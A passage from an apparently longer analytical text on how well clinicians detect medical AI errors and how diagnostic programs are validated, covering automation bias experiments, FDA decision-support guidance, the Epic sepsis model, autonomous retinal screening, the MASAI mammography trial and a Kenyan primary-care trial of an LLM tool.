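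This is a good argument for reading the reasoning when treating a patient, and some false statements are easy to catch. In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, GPT-4V described three CT images when there were two, an error anyone could have noticed. If the model cites a guideline, the doctor can check that it exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. She can also look up the false claim about a five-day threshold for mania if the response repeats it, but if the model followed the bare assertion without mentioning it, the response contains no such claim to check.

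A false statement in a model's reasoning is a reason to investigate the diagnosis, but often not to reject it. GPT-4V answered 38 of the 207 questions incorrectly, or 18%. Suppose that the reasoning behind all 38 was flawed, as it was behind about 60 of the correct answers. Then 38 of about 98 flawed explanations, or 39%, would have come with a wrong answer. That is roughly twice the error rate for all the questions, but most of the flawed explanations would still have come with a correct answer.

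Written reasoning that contains only true statements also gives a doctor limited reassurance, because the model may have left out the evidence against its diagnosis. Whether the doctor notices the omission depends on their own knowledge. Across the nine specialties in Jin and colleagues' study, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more hidden flaws (a rank correlation of 0.917), though differences between the specialties' questions could explain some of this. Even the weaker physicians had the official explanations to help them, which a doctor would not have for a new patient.

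Before approving a model, a clinic can use its own records to test whether hints change the model's diagnoses. It could take 50 old cases in which the referral letter suggested a diagnosis that later proved wrong, and give the model each case several times with the suggestion and several times without it. If the model often adopts the wrong suggestion, doctors who want a second opinion should leave their colleagues' guesses out of the case history.

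## Experiments on whether clinicians notice when a program is wrong

US law relies on doctors to check the advice of some programs. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. Clinics can use an exempt program without the FDA first examining evidence that it works, so the doctor's own check matters more.

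The pneumothorax program would not qualify, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. A program that lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms and laboratory values could qualify, but its status is less clear if it uses a language model. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how products that use AI can meet the exemption's conditions.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

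The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the exemption. To meet the condition about independent review, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information and how good it must be;
- a plain-language description of how they built and validated the program, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
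- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input.

These recommendations are not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in another way. Most of the items on the list describe the program in general, much like the "institutional explanations" that Theunissen and Browning propose. A doctor could learn from them that the developers tested the program on few pregnant women. To judge whether the program is wrong about a particular pregnant patient, the doctor needs the last item. The FDA adds that it is helpful to show how the program applied its logic to that patient.

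The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An FDA official gives the example of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a version that estimates a patient's future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington notes that the FDA has still not said how it distinguishes time-sensitive decisions from others.

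The FDA also considers how automated a program is, because of automation bias. The bias can cause errors of commission, in which a doctor follows bad advice, for example by putting a drain into a healthy chest because the program flagged a collapsed lung. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because the program did not prompt her, for example by sending patient D home because the program flagged nothing. The FDA says the bias increases when a decision is urgent.

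*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is a fair criticism of the guidance, but there is newer evidence from medicine. That evidence matters because the legal condition concerns what the developer intends, so a program can meet it even if the doctors who use it rarely notice its mistakes. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability.

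### Biased predictions with and without heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues reported an experiment on this question in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short written cases, each with a chest X-ray, about real patients with respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), adds that each clinician saw six predictions from a program.

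Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Diagnostic accuracy |
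|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 73% |
| Accurate model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | about −9 | about 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians had the evidence they needed to reject the predictions, since highlighted bones are a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

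A program like this could still raise average accuracy. Suppose it behaves like the accurate model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On these figures, clinicians shown no heat maps would become less accurate overall only if more than about a fifth of patients received biased predictions. But if the biased predictions all concerned patients over 80, only those patients would be diagnosed less accurately, and the average would not show it.

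Another study also found that heat maps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a program's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, and the last increase was not statistically significant. The experiment on lung lesions that Hatherley and colleagues cite found heat maps more helpful, so the benefit may depend on the task. Finding a small lesion depends partly on looking in the right place, and a heat map can help with that.

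### How experience affects automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

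| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong about more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right, all three experience groups did almost equally well. A hospital that watched its radiologists use a program only on easy cases that the program got right would therefore learn little about which of them could catch the program's mistakes.

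These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made with no advice. The ratings are also finely graded, and a rating that is off by one category may not change a patient's treatment.

### Written explanations for radiologists

Written reasons might help more than heat maps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. They wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A control group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step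 reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to be easily explained by chance.

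Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise a model's errors. The table supports this in comparison with a list of five diagnoses, which seems to have discouraged radiologists from thinking of others. It doesn't support it in comparison with a single diagnosis, because radiologists given one diagnosis with almost no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over a single diagnosis because radiologists followed correct advice somewhat more often and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way.

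Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they counted only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, so the results depend heavily on which four they were. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes and produce more persuasive reasoning for them.

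The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty step-by-step explanation, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. Following a right diagnosis did not harm those patients, but a clinic that has doctors read a model's reasoning before approving its diagnosis relies on them to notice such faults.

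*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar test with rare blood diseases. Physicians first diagnosed each case alone, then saw a model's answer and finally saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first, or was worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. This evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the effect of the reasoning runs from an odds ratio of 7 to nearly 7,000, and a physician whose diagnosis stayed the same may have ignored bad advice. The physicians did tend to rate biased answers neutrally or negatively, so some may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing the right diagnosis.

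### Doctors who reject good advice

Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, although radiologists would have been more accurate than GPT-4 if they had kept all of its correct diagnoses and corrected some of its errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same pattern in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among physicians who could use a language model and 74% among those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who could not use it.

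A doctor checking a program's diagnosis may therefore accept a wrong one or reject a right one. To know whether the check protects patients, a hospital has to measure how often each error happens, because doctors who rejected every diagnosis would catch every mistake but make the program useless. A model alone beat doctors on written cases, but this is not a reason to remove the doctors, because choosing the relevant facts is a large part of their work and someone had already done it for those cases.

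### Comparison cases

Some researchers have tried to design displays that make checking easier. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed doctors four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the condition the program was diagnosing. If the program diagnosed a collapsed lung, for example, the doctor could check whether her patient's X-ray resembled four confirmed cases.

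Solomon and colleagues tested whether 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, noticed when a program was wrong. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four kinds of help. The researchers chose the X-rays so that a neural network diagnosed two-thirds of them correctly.

| What physicians saw with the X-ray | Accuracy when the network was right | Accuracy when the network was wrong |
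|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 24% |
| The network's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four comparison X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The comparison X-rays may have helped physicians a little when the network was right, but the interval around the 69% runs from 57% to 81%, so the difference from the other displays could be due to chance. When the network was wrong, no display had a noticeable effect.

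Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians trust AI too much. They also mention another explanation, that the X-rays the network got wrong were hard for everyone. This is probably true, since physicians who saw no advice were right about only 24% of them. The biased models in Jabbour's experiment did lower clinicians' accuracy, probably because the researchers had planted the errors, so many of them affected patients who were not especially hard to diagnose.

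A doctor reviewing a program's output would miss two kinds of error: those where the program's answer led her away from a correct diagnosis, and those where she would have been wrong without it. The clinic can prevent the first kind by withholding the program's answer until she has made her own diagnosis. That won't help with the second kind, and neither will a better explanation of the answer, because she needs more information about the patient, such as a CT scan.

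### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

Hatherley and colleagues suggested that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the program's. This should make wrong suggestions less likely to influence them, but it may also reduce the benefit of right ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

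The neurosurgeons first read the brain scans unaided, and their accuracy rose by about five points after they saw the program's predictions. Some of that gain may have come from having a second look. In the study of blood diseases, physicians also answered first, but many of them still did no better, or did worse, after seeing a biased answer from the model. Neither experiment compared doctors who answered first with doctors who saw the program's answer first, so neither can show how much answering first protects doctors from a program's errors.

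Asking for the doctor's judgement first is much less of a drawback when a clinic is deciding whether to approve a program, because the reviewers are there to measure the program and it doesn't matter if they benefit less from its advice. The two doctors who reviewed 200 X-rays could have written down their own readings first and had someone else count the differences. MYCIN's graders were asked to do something similar in the meningitis study. The clinic would still have only a concordance rate, but the program's answers would not have inflated it.

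### What clinicians say they want

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most said they did not particularly need to understand how a future program reached its conclusions, as long as it was guaranteed to be highly accurate. Some compared the program's reasoning to their own judgement, which relies partly on instinct after years of reading ECGs. Others said that nobody has time to study a program's reasons in an emergency. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," which supports the FDA's doubts about independent review under time pressure.

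A few disagreed and thought explanations would reveal a program's weaknesses, make it easier to trust and let them reassure patients that doctors understand their machines. Many also liked displays that coloured the part of the ECG the program had used. One doctor said the colour "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". That is a reason for caution, because the heat maps also coloured part of the image when Jabbour's biased models reached wrong conclusions.

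The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and word of mouth, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. Preferences also don't show which display works best. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, but their accuracy with each format differed.

The clinicians mainly wanted guaranteed accuracy rather than an explanation, and that guarantee also can't be provided at the bedside. Someone else has to test the program first. If the hospital approved it because doctors would check each result, nobody has guaranteed its accuracy.

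### From single cases to a whole program

These experiments matter most to hospitals that rely on the treating doctor to catch a program's errors. Suppose a program gives the wrong diagnosis to 200 of 10,000 patients. If doctors follow wrong advice 30% of the time, as the radiologists did when shown step-by-step reasoning, 60 patients will get the program's wrong diagnosis. If they follow it 80% of the time, as the radiologists did in the worst case when shown a list of five, 160 will. The program is equally accurate in both cases, so to judge the risk a hospital also has to test doctors with the display they will use.

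The results also matter for doctors who review a sample before approval, because the upper limit on a program's error rate depends on how many errors reviewers notice. The experiments differ too much to give a single detection rate, but a clinic can measure its own, for example by mixing 40 deliberately wrong outputs into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%, and find no other errors in 250 cases, the upper limit is about 2%, instead of the 1.2% that would apply if they noticed every error. This estimate holds only for errors like the planted ones, so a clinic that plants obvious errors will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

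Reviewers have an advantage over the clinicians in these experiments because they are looking for errors and can compare patients. A doctor who sees one 84-year-old with a prediction of pneumonia has little reason to suspect a bias. But a reviewer who sorts 200 predictions by age could see that the program predicts pneumonia for almost everyone over 80, and could then check how many of them had it. Clinicians might therefore find a fault in a table that they would miss in single cases, if someone thinks to sort the table by the right feature.

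### What vignettes leave out

In a vignette, a clinician can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In a hospital, a radiologist may read the same X-ray an hour later, a nurse may notice that the patient is getting worse, and the patient may come back the next day. Clinicians would have corrected some of the wrong diagnoses in these experiments by then. Follow-up helps less with errors that nobody has reason to revisit, such as a prescription mistakenly renewed for a patient who feels well.

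Other differences between vignettes and practice make these experiments overstate how often clinicians notice errors. Participants had no other patients waiting. They also saw errors often. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the study of comparison cases, the network was wrong about a third of the X-rays. A doctor whose program errs once in 100 patients has much less reason to stay alert.

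Familiarity with a program could make clinicians trust it less or more. The British clinicians had learned to distrust the readings that ECG machines print, partly because teachers had told them to ignore them and partly because they had seen false alarms. One remembered being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack but the clinician could not find it on the trace. Doctors learn about errors of this kind quickly because they can see that the reading is wrong. They may never hear about a small collapsed lung that both they and the program missed. After a year, they could be properly sceptical of the program's alarms but far too confident when it finds nothing.

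*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used static written cases. Its own experiment came closer to ordinary practice by giving physicians suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also found a sign of overreliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This result is at least a reason not to assume that doctors in a clinic behave like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.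 But if the chatbot usually wrote what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied it. To find out what happens when the chatbot is wrong, the researchers would have to identify the patients it was wrong about, which requires knowing their correct diagnoses.

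## Measuring programs against patient outcomes

Doctors often learn the correct diagnosis only later. Researchers can then compare a program's outputs with what happened to patients instead of with a clinician's opinion. London's case for relying on accuracy depends on these tests.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but it is often unclear at first which patients have sepsis. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a program that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospitalisations.

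Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The table shows the results when the program raised an alert at a score of 6 or more.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

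The program had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. This was better than chance, because it alerted on 18% of hospitalisations and random alerts at that rate would have caught 18% of the cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the 843 cases it caught, doctors had given antibiotics in time anyway, and only 183 were patients whose antibiotics were late.

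Doctors who reviewed a sample of alerts would have noticed many of the false ones. They would have had no reason to look at the 1,709 missed cases, because the program raised no alert for them.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two AUCs to what Epic had trained the program to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, and these, like the chest drain, are a sign that a doctor already suspects the disease. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

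Singh said that the two groups had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, but the lower one is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants earlier warnings.

### The new version of the sepsis program

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, about what Epic had reported or better. The old version ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and it did worse than the new version at every site. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the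 old version in August 2025.

For each site, the researchers found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
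| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan set its alert threshold at 37 because that worked at Emory, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

The cases in the last column were patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic says the program's scores are unreliable in that situation, so the researchers excluded these patients. But they got no usable warning, and counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

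False alarms remained common, though the measured rate depends on how they are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. Counting each score, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. An alert two days before sepsis begins can count as a success when the whole stay is counted once, but the nurse who receives it has to decide whether the patient needs help now.

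The reference standard in the four-site test also depended partly on doctors. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis counted as no sepsis. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. Their study was not designed to show whether the program saves lives.

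### A retinal program that works without a doctor

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy. It was the first program in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the evidence, which involved 900 people with diabetes who were not known to have retinopathy. At least one of the researchers lists IDx, the company behind the program, as an affiliation, so the safeguards in the trial's design are important.

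The developers locked the program before the trial began, so they could not adjust it to the results. In discussion with the FDA, the researchers had set targets of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. After about four hours of training, ordinary staff at ten primary care offices took the photographs for the program. Expert photographers then took separate images for a reading centre in Wisconsin, which graded each patient's disease. Those images covered more than twice as much of the retina and included OCT scans, which show swelling that a flat photograph can miss.

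| | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results exceeded their targets, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The reading centre could not fully grade 40 people. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would still have been 80.7%. The program could not give a result for another 33 people because their photographs were too poor. Ten of those people had the disease, so a clinic should refer patients without a result to an eye doctor.

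An almost identical program had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Experts in that study had set the correct answers from the same photographs the program analysed, so missing disease that the photographs didn't show did not lower its measured sensitivity. In the trial, OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The reading centre's experts could identify the swelling from photographs in only six of them, but the program flagged 16 of the 19 as having eye disease. Experts grading the program from photographs alone might have marked some of those correct results as errors.

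The trial measured whether the program found diabetic retinopathy, but not whether patients kept their sight. Its authors consider detection a good guide to that outcome because early detection and treatment of the disease are known to prevent blindness. The program also checks for only this one disease. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, so a patient with a clear result still needs other eye examinations.

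Other developers have since run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another autonomous program, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the program.

### Mammography in 106,000 women

A program can find more disease without improving patients' health, for instance if the extra disease would never have harmed them. The Swedish MASAI trial therefore also counted the cancers that screening had missed.

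The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so its results reflect any mistakes radiologists made because they trusted the program.

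AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. After the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancers found could still have been due to chance (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, but it was clear in the full trial.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

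| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was not much worse than standard reading, allowing for an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in its headline, which goes further than the result supports.

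About two-thirds of the increase in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI support had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%. Whether finding more cancers helped women depends on how the additional cancers would have developed without treatment. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which an expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

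The trial needed so many women because interval cancers are rare. With 1,000 women in each group, the researchers would have expected about two interval cancers per group, and they could not have distinguished a difference of one or two from chance. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of cancers, and only 175 occurred among the 106,000 women. If AI support does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need roughly half a million women to distinguish that reduction from no effect.

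### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Trials of language models in real care have the same problem, because most patients who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes.

An earlier study by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Some of the study's authors worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. The reduction in errors was promising, but the study did not settle whether patients got better.

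Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with the tool.

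| Result | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Experts judged the treatment plan appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 | 94 of 4,654 | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Patient died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

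The tool improved what clinicians wrote, but the trial did not find a clear effect on patient outcomes. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool in the unadjusted results, but less often after an adjustment that compares patients within the same clinic. The results probably differ because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

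Experts judged the diagnoses and plans by reading 2,000 patient records, which is a form of output review. A tool that tells clinicians what is missing from their notes could improve the records more than the care. But the tool may also have improved care in ways the trial could not measure. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days may be too short to see later benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her notice a likely heart defect in an infant, and that a specialist confirmed the defect. Finding it could matter to the child for years, but would probably not change a count of treatment failures after two weeks.

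Clinicians also often rejected the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which it had raised its most serious warning. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of the cases, and the experts thought that 72% of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model would not do much to stop clinicians from rejecting safe advice.

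Reviewers attributed no harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Researchers calculated that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

### Silent running and local checks

Few hospitals can run a trial of this size, but any hospital with good records can run a new program silently, as described earlier, and later compare the program's results with the patients' diagnoses.

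It is best to measure a program against patient outcomes before doctors start using it, because their reactions change the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and prevent sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. If it leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them, it may look correct. Once a hospital depends on a program, it may be too late to run it silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis program this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

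Silent running also lets a hospital choose a threshold that suits its own patients. The old sepsis program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre therefore can't assume it will get the same results as a community hospital. But silent running can't show how doctors will respond to the program.

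### Monitoring and updates

After approval, staff can monitor some measures every day, such as how often the program flags patients. Suppose the pneumothorax program normally flags 50 of every 1,000 patients, but flags 90 in the month after the clinic installs a new X-ray machine. The increase is a quick warning of distribution shift, but it doesn't show whether the extra alerts are wrong. To learn that, the clinic has to compare them with CT scans. It also has to follow up a random sample of the patients the program cleared, because the program could miss more disease without changing its number of alerts.

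Monitoring is harder when doctors act on the program's results, for the same reason that silent running is best done early. Wong and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

An update can change a program's performance. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version therefore mainly flagged more of the cancers radiologists had already found, and was no better at flagging those they had missed. In a system like MASAI's, an update could also change how many women have two radiologists read their mammograms, and the original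 trial could not measure that change.

In the United States, a company can agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan cover:

- the changes the company intends to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce each one;
- what effects the changes could have.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application each time. It still needs a new application for any change that falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains.

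The maker of the pneumothorax program might plan to retrain it for new X-ray machines. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of X-rays from newly arrived patients, with CT scans as the reference standard. But because the company would reuse these X-rays for every update, it might gradually fit the program to them. So a clinic should rerun its own test cases after an update, even if the FDA has approved the plan.

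Some changes call for a new study. When the makers of the retinal program paired it with a cheaper handheld camera, it had to work with one picture of each eye instead of two, and the pictures had less contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how they tested the new combination at eight primary care sites, using publicly registered measures of success. The company paid for the study, but the FDA advised on its design.

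### What a trial leaves unknown

Trials take so long that a newer version of the program may be available by the time the results appear. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time radiologists could use a newer version of the program. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI had released much stronger models before the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed measure of what such tools can do. A newer model might do better, but a hospital that cites the trial to support using one is guessing that the results still apply.

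A trial's results also may not hold in other settings. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct there than it would elsewhere. In a rural clinic with fewer staff, it could prevent more mistakes, or it could recommend tests and treatments that the clinic doesn't have.

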